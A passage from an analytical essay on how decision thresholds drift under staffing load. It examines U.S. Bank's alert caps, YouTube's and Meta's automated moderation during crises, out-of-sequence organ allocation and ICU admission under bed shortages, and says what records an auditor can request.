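The rules may soon change. In April 2026 FinCEN published a proposed rule it calls a fundamental reform, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). According to a law-firm analysis, Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), banks would have to direct more resources toward higher-risk customers and activities than toward lower-risk ones, and supervisors could not criticise them for doing so. The Federal Reserve proposed similar rules in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' program rules as proposals and noted that the Federal Reserve's enforcement would focus on "significant or systemic" failures.

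These proposals would not obviously permit what U.S. Bank did. Limiting alerts to what 30 people can clear is different from moving investigators from low-risk to high-risk alerts, because the limit is based on headcount rather than risk. In practice the difference may be hard to see, since a bank could describe almost any cap as a way to free staff for more serious cases. An auditor should therefore ask how the bank chose which alerts to drop. U.S. Bank capped the rules that generated the most alerts and kept the caps after its own tests showed how much the caps missed, which would be hard to defend as an allocation by risk.

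Regulators elsewhere still find banks with too few people to handle their alerts. In 2026 Monaco fined UBS €6 million for several failings, including this one, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Fined €6 Million by Monaco Over Repeated Dirty Money Failures*.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube also ran short of reviewers, but its standard moved toward more refusals. Its software normally flags videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers, who clear millions of them each quarter. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices, YouTube announced that its software would start removing some content without human review.

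YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains why the company let its software remove more videos, knowing that some of them would be innocent. The alternative was to limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. On violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

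Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the totals, from which the shares in the last two rows follow:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

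YouTube described removals as having more than doubled, although on these figures they rose by a factor of about 1.9.

A change in case mix could also have raised the number of removals. The higher success rate of appeals is better evidence that the standard changed, and it fits YouTube's account of what it did. But it isn't an error rate, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those who did probably had stronger cases than the rest. YouTube also withheld strikes, the formal warnings that count against a channel, from most videos that it removed without human review, which may have given creators less reason to appeal. In addition, the removals and reinstatements reported for a quarter don't fully match, because Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* counts each reinstatement in the quarter when it happens, even if the removal came earlier. To estimate the error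 rate, an auditor would need people to review a random sample of the removed videos.

By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company had decided to "err on the side of making sure that our users were protected" (Tubefilter, 2020).

YouTube announced its wider use of automated removal in blog posts, but the public changelog for its enforcement reports, where an auditor might look first, has no entry for it. The changelog does have a June 2020 entry on a new way of counting appeals, so anyone comparing appeals across that year has to check that the figures use the same definition.

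Facebook lost reviewers in the same months, but this led it to remove less of some kinds of content. The company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury and posts that exploited children, so it acted on fewer of them when it had fewer reviewers, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020). Facebook acted on 1.7 million suicide and self-injury posts on its own platform in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). On Instagram, which the company also owns, the number rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

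Staffing probably explains only part of this. Facebook's figure had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and most of that first quarter came before the lockdowns.

### Meta after 7 October 2023

Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses programs called classifiers to score each post by how likely it is to break a rule. It automatically removes posts that score above a threshold.

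Violent content surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza. Meta lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, explains in *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) that the lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts where it had limited capacity for human review, but more likely to remove acceptable ones.

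The Board did not publish the thresholds. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Meta lowered its threshold for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories, where such content kept appearing. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley, 2023) also described a second tightening that applied only there and drew objections from Muslim employees. On these figures, Meta would have left up a comment scoring 30% anywhere in the region before the attack. Afterwards, it would have removed the comment if it came from the Palestinian territories, but not if it came from Israel.

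If the scores were accurate probabilities, one in five comments scoring exactly 80% would be acceptable, compared with three in four scoring exactly 25%. A Meta spokesperson defended the lower threshold by saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. A change in the mix of comments is not by itself a reason to move the threshold. Lowering it could be justified if the classifier was scoring rule-breaking comments from the area too low, but Meta would have to show that it was.

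The Board's first case concerned an Instagram video from the second week of November that showed injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had given a high-confidence score. No person looked at the video at either stage. After the Board selected the case, Meta concluded that it should have left the video up behind a warning screen, and restored it.

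The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have made the error more likely. But a high-confidence score might have exceeded the old threshold too, so the case is stronger evidence about the missing human review than about the threshold. The appeal could not correct the classifier's mistake because, like the removal, it relied on a classifier score. When software decides appeals, a low reversal rate is weak evidence of accuracy. YouTube's reinstatement figures are much more informative because its appeals go to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision.

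The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not that safety concerns justify erring toward removing graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes. It also noted that the situation in Gaza in November differed from the first days after the attack, when attackers used social media to broadcast their atrocities. It urged Meta to publish how many posts its software removes under each policy and what share of those decisions people later reverse.

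Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but it had still not restored the old ones by 11 December, more than nine weeks after the attack. No public record seems to establish whether or when it later did. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documented more than 1,050 takedowns and other restrictions on content about Palestine. However, a collection of known cases doesn't give an error rate, because it doesn't include a count of correct removals.

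Reviewer capacity also determined who benefited from an exception. Meta at first removed all videos that showed identifiable hostages at the moment of their capture. Around 20 October, it began to allow them behind a warning screen if people shared them to inform others or condemn the attack. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) found that Meta initially did this only for accounts in its "cross-check" programme, which guarantees additional human review to selected users. Meta cited uncertainty about its capacity for human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, almost four weeks after the exception began, and announced it publicly on 5 December.

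### How the default outcome sets the direction

A simple model shows why the same shortage can make one gatekeeper more lenient and another stricter. Suppose software scores posts from 0 to 1, passes everything below 0.6, removes everything above 0.9 and sends the rest to reviewers. In one week, 1,000 posts fall between the two cutoffs, and a full review would find that 300 of them break the rules. Now suppose no reviewers are available.

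If unexamined posts pass, the operating threshold for removal rises to 0.9 and 300 harmful posts stay up. If the software removes unexamined posts, the threshold falls to 0.6 and 700 acceptable posts come down. The default therefore determines which way the threshold drifts, and the harm depends on how many items go unexamined and what kind they are.

YouTube made this choice openly. U.S. Bank's default followed from its system's design. The software scored a month's transactions after the payments had gone through, so it could not hold them up. If it raised no alert, the payment stood and the bank usually filed no report. A company can also have different defaults for different kinds of content, as Facebook did in 2020, depending on how far it trusts its software to decide alone.

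The default also tells an auditor where to look for errors:

| Case | What happened to unexamined items | Errors to expect | Most useful sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | No report | Missed suspicious activity | Items just below the alert threshold |
| Facebook, self-injury posts, 2020 | Stayed up | Harmful posts left up | Flagged posts that nobody reviewed |
| YouTube, 2020 | Removed | Wrongful removals | Videos removed without human review |
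| Meta, 2023 | Removed | Wrongful removals | Posts that scored between the new and old thresholds |

Posts between Meta's new and old thresholds are especially informative because they were removed automatically only because of the emergency setting. Sampling only below the threshold can make a system look better than it is. In mid-2020, such a test at YouTube would probably have found fewer missed violations than usual, because the software was removing so much more, but the sample would have included none of the innocent videos it had taken down.

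### What to request

An auditor should ask for original records and not rely on summaries. At U.S. Bank, the chief compliance officer deleted references to the alert caps from a 2013 presentation for the chief executive. When new managers took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the bank's monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved. The OCC had recommended an independent check of the monitoring software, but the manager who ran the software wrote the review and asked a colleague to read it and sign. These are the records to request:

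- **Configuration history.** This should give every past value of each threshold, with the date, the reason and the person who made the change. It should cover each region, language and group of accounts separately, since a companywide figure would have hidden Meta's stricter threshold for the Palestinian territories.
- **Limits on volume.** These include alert caps, fixed monthly totals and waiting periods such as the 90-day rule. The auditor should also ask which items never enter the system.
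- **Staffing plans.** Monthly headcounts, backlogs and refused requests for staff can be set beside the configuration history. If a threshold moved soon after a shortage and nobody recorded new evidence about risk, load is the likely cause.
- **Past tests.** The operator should hand over the results of tests it has discontinued, along with its reasons for stopping them.
- **Default outcomes.** For each queue, the auditor needs to know what happens to an item when time or staff run out, and whether a person or the software decides appeals.
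- **Individual decisions.** A useful log records each item's score, the threshold in force at the time and whether a person reviewed it. With those details, the Board could have checked whether the Al-Shifa video would have failed Meta's old threshold.
- **Temporary settings.** Each should have a start date, someone who approved it, a condition for ending it and an expiry date. If there is no expiry date, the auditor should treat the emergency threshold as the operator's current standard and test it as such.

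## Checking exception routes: organs allocated out of sequence

Staff can also shift a standard without changing any software settings, by sending more items around the stated procedure. Organ donation in the United States is a well-documented example. In 2018, about 1 in 45 transplanted organs went to someone outside the official order. By 2024, nearly 1 in 5 did, according to He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*.

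### The match run

Nonprofit groups called organ procurement organizations recover organs from deceased donors and find recipients for them. For each organ, a computer program produces a match run, a ranked list of eligible patients. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. A patient's place on the list for a kidney depends mainly on waiting time (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*). Distance also counts, and the rules give priority to children and to people whose immune systems make a match hard to find.

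The organization works down the list, offering the kidney to each patient's transplant hospital, which accepts or declines on the patient's behalf. Meanwhile the kidney is kept in cold storage, and the longer it stays there, the worse it tends to work after the transplant. After too many refusals, it may go unused.

To leave the list, an organization enters a bypass code for the patients next in line and offers the kidney to a hospital it expects will accept it. That hospital may choose any of its own patients, whatever their position on the list. The skipped hospitals may never learn that a kidney was available. Yu and colleagues note that organizations can do this at any point on the list, at their own discretion. The point at which they leave the list is therefore an operating threshold that no written rule sets.

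Federal agencies have given procurement organizations conflicting signals about whether they may allocate organs out of sequence. One regulation lets a transplant hospital give an organ to a different patient if the organ would otherwise go to waste. According to OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, the Department of Health and Human Services says this power belongs to hospitals, not procurement organizations. The document adds that out-of-sequence allocation generally breaks the network's policies. But the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the same department, had earlier cited the same regulation when procurement organizations objected that they sometimes run out of time. CMS answered that the constraints of the allocation system did not justify failing to place a usable organ, according to a March 2025 plan by OPTN committees.

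### More offers for each transplant

Until March 2021, a kidney went first to patients in the donor's own service area, one of 57 in the country. OPTN then changed the rule, and a kidney now goes first to patients at any hospital within 250 nautical miles, with some preference for the nearest. The change was meant to make a patient's chances depend less on where they live, but it also gave each organization many more hospitals to deal with. *Increased volume of organ offers and decreased efficiency of kidney placement* (Cron, Husain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a donor hospital where the number of "local" transplant hospitals rose from 9 to 40.

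They compared the nine and a half months after the change with the same months of 2020:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Median offers per hospital per month | 115 | 195 |
| Median transplants per hospital per month | 6 | 6 |
| Median hospitals tried before the first acceptance | 2 | 4 |
| Median hours in cold storage | 17.1 | 19.3 |
| Recovered kidneys that nobody used | 20.7% | 24.4% |
| Donors with an out-of-sequence allocation | 3.3% | 5.6% |

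Hospitals assessed 70% more offers to perform about the same number of transplants. Doctors at one hospital spent 25 hours a month on offers, assuming a conservative nine minutes each.

Cron and colleagues found that out-of-sequence allocation jumped by 2.0 percentage points when the rule changed, after allowing for existing trends and for the age and quality of donors. The sudden jump is good evidence that load led organizations to depart from the list. It is not conclusive, because the earlier period was the first year of the pandemic and organizations were also starting to recover kidneys from more complicated donors.

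In November 2020 CMS set donation and transplant rates that organizations must meet to receive Medicare and Medicaid payments, and the requirement took effect in August 2022, according to *Introducing Machine Perfusion into Routine Clinical Practice for Liver Transplantation*. This put separate pressure on organizations to place kidneys, whether or not they follow the list, because a transplant rate goes up whichever patient gets the organ.

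Out-of-sequence allocation kept growing long after the rule change. It accounted for 340 kidney transplants in 2020 (2.3%) and 2,931 in 2023 (15.8%), according to *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*. Yu and colleagues, who also searched free-text notes for exceptions, counted 4,595 in 2024 (22.6%). For livers, Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* that the share rose from 5% in 2019 to 18% in 2024.

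### Two kidneys from one donor

An organization might allocate kidneys out of sequence more often because its kidneys have become harder to place. The usual measure of kidney quality, the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), runs from 0% for the kidneys expected to last longest to 100% for those expected to fail soonest. It can't show whether an organization's kidneys have become harder to place, because it omits much of what surgeons consider.

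Yu and colleagues got around the problem by comparing kidneys from the same donor, which share the donor's age and medical history, the procurement organization and the match run. They found 4,313 donors from 2020 to 2024 whose first kidney went to a patient in sequence and whose second went out of sequence. For example, if hospitals accepted the two kidneys at positions 30 and 150 in the match run and the first bypass code appeared at position 100, the first kidney was in sequence and the second was not.

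| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second kidneys placed out of sequence | 97 | 323 | 881 | 1,315 | 1,698 |
| Organizations that did this | 15 | 46 | 56 | 55 | 56 |
| Median list position at the first bypass | 393 | 66 | 46 | 27 | 28 |
| Median hospitals tried before the first bypass | 14 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

By 2024 all 56 organizations were allocating kidneys out of sequence, and they typically started at position 28 instead of 393. The kidneys' median KDPI hardly changed, from 54% in 2020 to 55% in 2024. When organizations left the list before position 100, the earlier refusals were less likely to concern the donor or the organ and more likely to concern the intended recipient.

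But the fall in list position probably exaggerates how much sooner organizations gave up. The number of hospitals they tried before doing so fell only from 14 to 10, and it barely changed between 2020 and 2021, when most of the drop in position came. The new geography may explain this by mixing patients from many hospitals at the top of a list. An organization could then reach ten hospitals within a few dozen names, whereas the older lists could contain hundreds of patients from a few local hospitals. An auditor who tracks a threshold across a rule change should check that its units still mean the same thing.

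The pairs are also not perfectly matched. One kidney may have an injury or unusual anatomy that the national data don't record. Right kidneys made up 58% of those placed out of sequence, and surgeons often prefer the left because its vein is longer. The second kidney had gone unplaced for longer by the time an organization bypassed anyone.

In 2024, only 15% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first, although that hospital would be an obvious choice if the aim was to find a willing one quickly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. But the second kidneys also travelled farther than the first (a median of 164 nautical miles, against 122) and spent longer in cold storage, so the exceptions did not make placement more efficient in any obvious way.

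### Who received the second kidney

The recipients differed too:

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median list position at acceptance | 9 | 462 |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Female | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Associate degree or higher | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
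| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Some of these gaps arise because the list ranks people mainly by waiting time, so a kidney that goes to someone far down the list will usually go to someone who has waited less. The differences in insurance and education are harder to justify, since neither is a ground for priority. But they don't prove that anyone favoured richer patients, because people who join the list before they need dialysis may also be better insured.

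Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys and other recipients. After adjustment, the out-of-sequence group died at 0.84 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02), and the result for kidney survival was similar. This makes a large harm to the recipients unlikely. But the adjustment did not include time on dialysis. The out-of-sequence group had spent less time on it, which may have hidden some harm from longer cold storage. The comparison also leaves out the patients whom the organizations skipped.

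### How the records hid the change

An auditor would normally count out-of-sequence allocations by their bypass codes. Three codes identify them explicitly, but staff can also choose code 799, "other, specify", and type a reason. A count based only on the explicit codes misses allocations recorded this way. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* examined the typed reasons and found 122 transplants that were clearly out of sequence in 2021 and 430 in 2023. By then they made up 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants, and five organizations were responsible for 66% of them.

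Counting every use of code 799 causes the opposite error. Staff also use it for ordinary reasons, such as to mark patients on a newly generated list if their hospitals already declined. OPTN's plan therefore calls for someone to read the typed reasons.

Organizations also overwrite responses. In a letter of 2 December, HRSA (2025) described a practice called an "open offer", in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate. The procurement organization typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no", so the final record does not show that the hospital reassigned an organ it had accepted for the first patient, or that the backup candidate never received an offer. HRSA also found responses changed from "yes" or "no" to "bypass", and from "no" to "yes". It warned that the final data do not reliably show what happened, because they hold only the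 latest response for each patient.

Organizations have 30 days to complete these records, and OPTN's plan describes the timestamps around organ recovery as unreliable. An auditor therefore needs the original log, with every change and the time someone made it.

If an organization leaves the list and still finds no hospital to accept the organ, the national data do not record the attempt. This omission can make exceptions look more successful than they are. In HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, a template from January 2026, a hypothetical organization allocated 156 organs out of sequence, and surgeons transplanted 154 of them. The resulting 99% success rate covers only organs that some hospital had accepted.

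The template is still a useful list of what to track: the rate of exceptions by organ, the codes used, the number of hospitals tried first, the position of the first bypass and the hospitals that benefit. If one hospital receives a much larger share of an organization's exceptions than of its ordinary allocations, the auditor can ask why.

### Do exceptions rescue organs?

Defenders of the practice argue that it saves kidneys that would otherwise spoil while the organization works through the list. *Fixing a Mismatch* says that, used properly, it is essential for salvaging organs at risk, and OPTN's operations and safety committee described it as an attempt to reduce waste in a system that can't handle increasingly complex donors.

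A study by Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, offers some support. They trained a model to predict whether a donor's kidneys would go unused, using medical data and the refusals hospitals had sent by the time surgeons cut off the organs' blood supply. The average predicted risk was 22% for donors whose kidneys were all placed in sequence, 40% for those with a kidney placed out of sequence and 72% for those whose kidneys all went unused. The order was the same among kidneys with similar KDPI scores.

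So organizations do tend to make exceptions for kidneys that are harder to place. But an exception doesn't necessarily save a kidney from going unused, since one with a 40% risk of going unused would probably have found a recipient anyway. Guan and colleagues say that their data can't show what would have happened without the exceptions. The data also omit failed attempts, which may make the kidneys that organizations try to place this way look easier to place than they are.

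Other evidence is less favourable. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys* reports that 41% of the exceptions involved kidneys with a KDPI below 50%, and that the growth of the practice did not appreciably change the share of kidneys used. Henson and colleagues found that organizations that made more exceptions for livers did not obtain more usable organs per donor, although hospitals that accepted more of these livers had higher acceptance rates overall.

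OPTN also points out that more organs went unused as exceptions increased, but waste might have risen even further without exceptions, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The figures since 2024 are a better test. In He and colleagues' data, the share of recovered kidneys that went unused fell from 30.3% to 28.0% while exceptions became less common. If exceptions had been saving many kidneys, we would expect waste to have risen. However, organizations also recovered 4% fewer kidneys and may have been more selective about which ones they took.

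### The fall since 2024

He and colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The share of transplanted kidneys that went out of sequence fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, but not among the kidneys with the worst scores:

| KDPI | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 35–85% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100% | 29.6% | 30.7% |
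| All | 20.2% | 16.8% |

The small rise in the 86–100% group could be due to chance. The pattern fits a moderate version of the defence, in which most of the exceptions organizations gave up were for kidneys that didn't need them.

One possible cause of the fall is a change to the KDPI. On 31 October 2024 OPTN removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the calculation, which gave many kidneys better scores and may have made hospitals more willing to accept them. A shift of kidneys between groups can't by itself account for the fall, because the overall share in the second year would still have been 20.2% if each group had kept its earlier rate. But the new formula also changed which kidneys belong in each group, so this calculation doesn't rule out the KDPI change as a cause.

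Federal scrutiny may also explain the fall. He and colleagues see a turning point after August 2025, when the government acted on out-of-sequence allocation and launched a public dashboard. Some of the fall seems to have come earlier. Across all organs, the share was 19% in 2024 and 15.2% in June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. Organizations may have been reacting to the health secretary's February order that OPTN draw up a remedy. Some may also have changed how they recorded exceptions, although no study has measured how often this happened.

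In HRSA's January 2026 template, which covers December 2024 to November 2025, the median organization allocated 15.5% of its organs out of sequence. The medians by organ were 18.5% for kidneys, 16.1% for livers, 10.7% for lungs and 4.9% for hearts. These medians across organizations are not directly comparable with the national figure of 16.8% for kidneys. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that for lungs the problem had "largely resolved itself". The 10.7% median doesn't obviously support that, but a recent drop might not show in a 12-month figure. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency now prepares compliance reports on all 55 remaining organizations, and a working group has drafted a faster official route for hard-to-place kidneys.

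### How much of the rise was due to load?

The 2.0-point jump in 2021 is the change most clearly linked to load, but it is only about a tenth of the rise in kidney exceptions between 2020 and 2024. The two measures differ slightly, since one counts donors and the other transplants. Load may have contributed more than a tenth, because offers per hospital were still climbing at the end of 2021 and organizations may have taken time to adapt.

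Other causes were possible. CMS's performance measures took effect during the steepest part of the rise. The share of transplanted kidneys from donors whose hearts had stopped before donation also grew, from 16% before the 2014 allocation rules to 33% after the 2021 rules, according to *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*. These donors' organs can be harder to place in time. Once a few organizations had left the list early without penalty, others may have copied them, which would fit the spread from 15 organizations to all 56.

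Exceptions recently fell by about a sixth, even though the 250-mile rule stayed in force and the number of recovered kidneys fell only slightly. This also suggests that organizations had a good deal of choice about making exceptions. Load may have helped start the practice without being the reason it continued.

None of these studies compares an organization's busy days with its quiet ones, which would be the most direct test. HRSA's reports track each organization's donors and exceptions by month. An analyst could pool these reports to check whether organizations leave the list sooner when they have more donors.

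## Separating a changed standard from changed cases: intensive care admissions

Unlike the organ studies, intensive care research has often compared busy days with quiet ones. The number of free beds in an intensive care unit (ICU) changes from hour to hour, and hospitals record how sick each patient is. But a lower admission rate on busy days doesn't prove that doctors applied a stricter standard, because the patients who arrived on those days may have been less sick or otherwise different. An auditor can test software by running the same case twice under different loads, but to study ICU admissions, the auditor has to find groups of patients similar enough to compare.

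Busy periods can bring sicker patients, as in a flu epidemic, but they can also bring healthier ones. Salazar, Passarella and colleagues (2025), in *The association of NICU capacity strain with neonatal mortality and morbidity*, studied 64,647 newborns in 30 South Carolina hospitals. They measured strain by how far the number of high-risk babies in a unit exceeded its yearly average. Babies born under the greatest strain had a 21% lower risk of death or serious complications than babies born under low strain. But babies born under high strain were also less often extremely premature (4%, compared with 7% under low strain) and more often born in smaller units. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the risk was 14% higher under high strain than under low strain.

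### Does the same patient get a bed?

*Does space make waste?* (Mery and Kahn, 2013) reviews a study by Stelfox and colleagues of 3,494 patients in three hospitals in Calgary, Canada, from 2007 to 2009. Staff had called an emergency team for each patient after they suddenly got worse on an ordinary ward. When no ICU bed was free, 11.6% of patients went to the ICU within two hours, compared with 21.4% when more than two beds were free. After adjustment for patient, responding staff and hospital characteristics, admission was 33% less likely with no bed free. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval from 57% less likely to 5% more likely), but the link between scarcer beds and fewer admissions was statistically significant. Between 32% and 34% of patients died in hospital, with no significant difference by the number of free beds.

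Mery and Kahn point out that when beds were plentiful, the sickest patients may have gone straight to the ICU without an emergency call, so the patients left in the study on quiet days would have been less sick. Those patients should need the ICU less often, so this bias would hide part of the fall in admissions rather than create it.

The largest of these studies covers 70,133 patients who entered 15 Californian hospitals through the emergency department. In *ICU Admission Control*, Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015) counted an ICU as busy if its occupancy one hour before the patient left the emergency department was in the top 5% for that unit. After adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis, two severity scores, the hospital, and the month, day and time of arrival, they found that a busy unit reduced the chance of admission by 53%. The unadjusted admission rates, calculated from their summary figures,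 were about 4% when the unit was busy and 10% when it was not. Admissions fell at every level of severity.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what counts as busy. When Kim and colleagues widened the definition from the top 5% to the top 10%, 15% or 25%, the fall became much smaller, and for some groups of patients it disappeared. In a separate analysis of the same patients, the team defined busy as 90% of beds occupied and found admission only 9% less likely among eligible patients. This fits the earlier example of a fixed cutoff, in which load has no effect until capacity runs out. An auditor who compares the busier half of the year with the quieter half could miss the change.

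*High ICU occupancy influences patient disposition from the ED* (2018) covers 3,067 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at three University of Pennsylvania hospitals. None needed life support on admission, so doctors had a real choice about whether to send them to the ICU. The study tested four measures of strain: ICU occupancy, ICU turnover, how sick the ICU's patients were, and ward occupancy. All four were associated with fewer ICU admissions, but after adjustment for patients' characteristics, only ICU occupancy still was. A 10% rise in occupancy, such as one more patient in a ten-bed unit, lowered the odds of admission by 13%. For a patient with an even chance of admission, that is a fall from 50% to about 47%.

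The clearest evidence that the patients were alike comes from England. Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, followed 12,380 ward patients in 48 National Health Service hospitals after a specialist had assessed them for critical care, which includes ICUs and high-dependency units:

| | No free beds | One free bed | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
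| Patients assessed | 988 | 1,353 | 10,039 |
| Average severity score at assessment | 15.2 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Specialist recommended critical care | 35.8% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Entered critical care within four hours | 8.8% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Entered critical care at any time | 25.0% | 31.4% | 37.6% |
| Died without critical care | 9.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Died within 90 days | 31.6% | 30.8% | 30.0% |

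Patients' severity scores were almost the same whether or not beds were free, but patients were less than half as likely to get a bed promptly when the unit was full. A change in the mix of patients therefore does not explain the drop well, unless they differed in ways the scores didn't measure.

### Where the decision changes

In England, the specialists' recommendations hardly varied with the number of free beds. The standard changed afterwards, when the hospital decided which recommended patients would get a bed and how soon, so an auditor who read only the recommendations would miss the shift.

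Elsewhere the medical judgement itself seems to have changed. In Calgary, doctors switched 14.9% of patients to comfort care when no bed was free, compared with 8.5% when more than two were. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* (Robert, Coudroy and colleagues, 2015) compared French ICUs where beds were scarcer with others where they were more available. Units in the first group had no free bed at some point on an average of 48 of the 90 days studied, against 30 in the second. The units with scarcer beds refused more patients for lack of a bed (19.1%, against 5.3%), but they also refused more as too sick to benefit (9.0%, against 6.3%). Because the units and their doctors differed, this comparison is weaker than one between busy and quiet days in the same unit. But it suggests that refusals caused by a bed shortage can be recorded as medical decisions.

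In Geneva, doctors' decisions changed before anyone asked for an ICU bed. Soon after a patient arrives, doctors there record a code status, which says what treatment to give if the patient gets worse and can rule out intensive care. *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity* (Bex, Guinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,122 COVID-19 patients from 2020. The odds that doctors ruled out the ICU were about 60% higher on days when critical care occupancy was between 100% and 139% of pre-pandemic capacity than on days when it was below 100%. When occupancy was above 139%, the odds were 71% higher. The comparison adjusted for age, other illnesses, breathing, social position and insurance.

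Only five of the 357 patients whom doctors had ruled out for intensive care reached the ICU. Switzerland had national guidelines for triage in a shortage, but officials never put them into effect, so the stated standard had not changed. Patients with private hospital insurance had about half the odds of being ruled out, even though the private units that this insurance pays for don't include intensive care. Occupancy rose and fell with the epidemic, so changes in treatment or in patients' wishes could explain some of the pattern. Still, an audit that starts with ICU referrals would miss the patients doctors had ruled out. An audit should instead start when a patient arrives or gets worse, and track both the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

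The auditor also needs the right measure of capacity. Valley, Schutz and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital factors that influence ICU admission decision-making*, interviewed 87 staff at eight Michigan hospitals and found that "full" often meant short of nurses. One hospital had nine ICU beds but usually enough nurses for eight patients, and calling in another nurse could take hours. Some units kept patients longer than necessary to avoid losing a nurse to another ward. An auditor who counted only beds would think the first unit had space when it had none, and would overestimate how many patients in the other units needed to be there.

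A hospital may also have no stated standard to compare its decisions with. In *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery* (2025), staff at a US veterans' hospital blamed varying ICU decisions on the lack of explicit admission criteria, and some didn't know whether any criteria existed. In such a hospital, the auditor can show that the operating threshold moves with load but not that it departs from a written rule.

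### Using occupancy as a substitute for chance

We can know that the standard moved without knowing whether the change hurt anyone. Comparing ICU patients with ward patients won't answer this, because doctors send the sickest people to the ICU. Keele, Harris and Grieve (2019), in *Does transfer to intensive care units reduce mortality?*, used the same English data and adjusted for three severity scores and other factors. ICU patients were still 7.2 percentage points more likely to die within 28 days. Intensive care is unlikely to have killed so many people. Doctors probably noticed signs of danger that the scores left out.

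A trial that assigned ICU beds at random would solve the problem, but it would be unethical. Researchers instead use an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets a treatment but has no other connection with how patients fare. The argument for using occupancy runs as follows:

1. Similar patients arrive at different times, some when the unit has free beds and some when it is full.
2. Those who arrive when beds are free are more likely to get one.
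3. If the two groups are alike on average, and a full unit affects patients only by keeping some of them out, any difference in deaths must come from the difference in admissions.
4. Dividing the difference in deaths by the difference in admissions gives the effect of admission.

With the unadjusted English figures for no free beds and for two or more, the calculation is

(31.6 − 30.0) / (8.8 − 21.2) = −0.13

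So prompt admission would lower the chance of death within 90 days by about 13 percentage points. Harris and colleagues' full model, which adjusts for severity and timing and uses all three levels of bed availability, gives a reduction of 7.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117).

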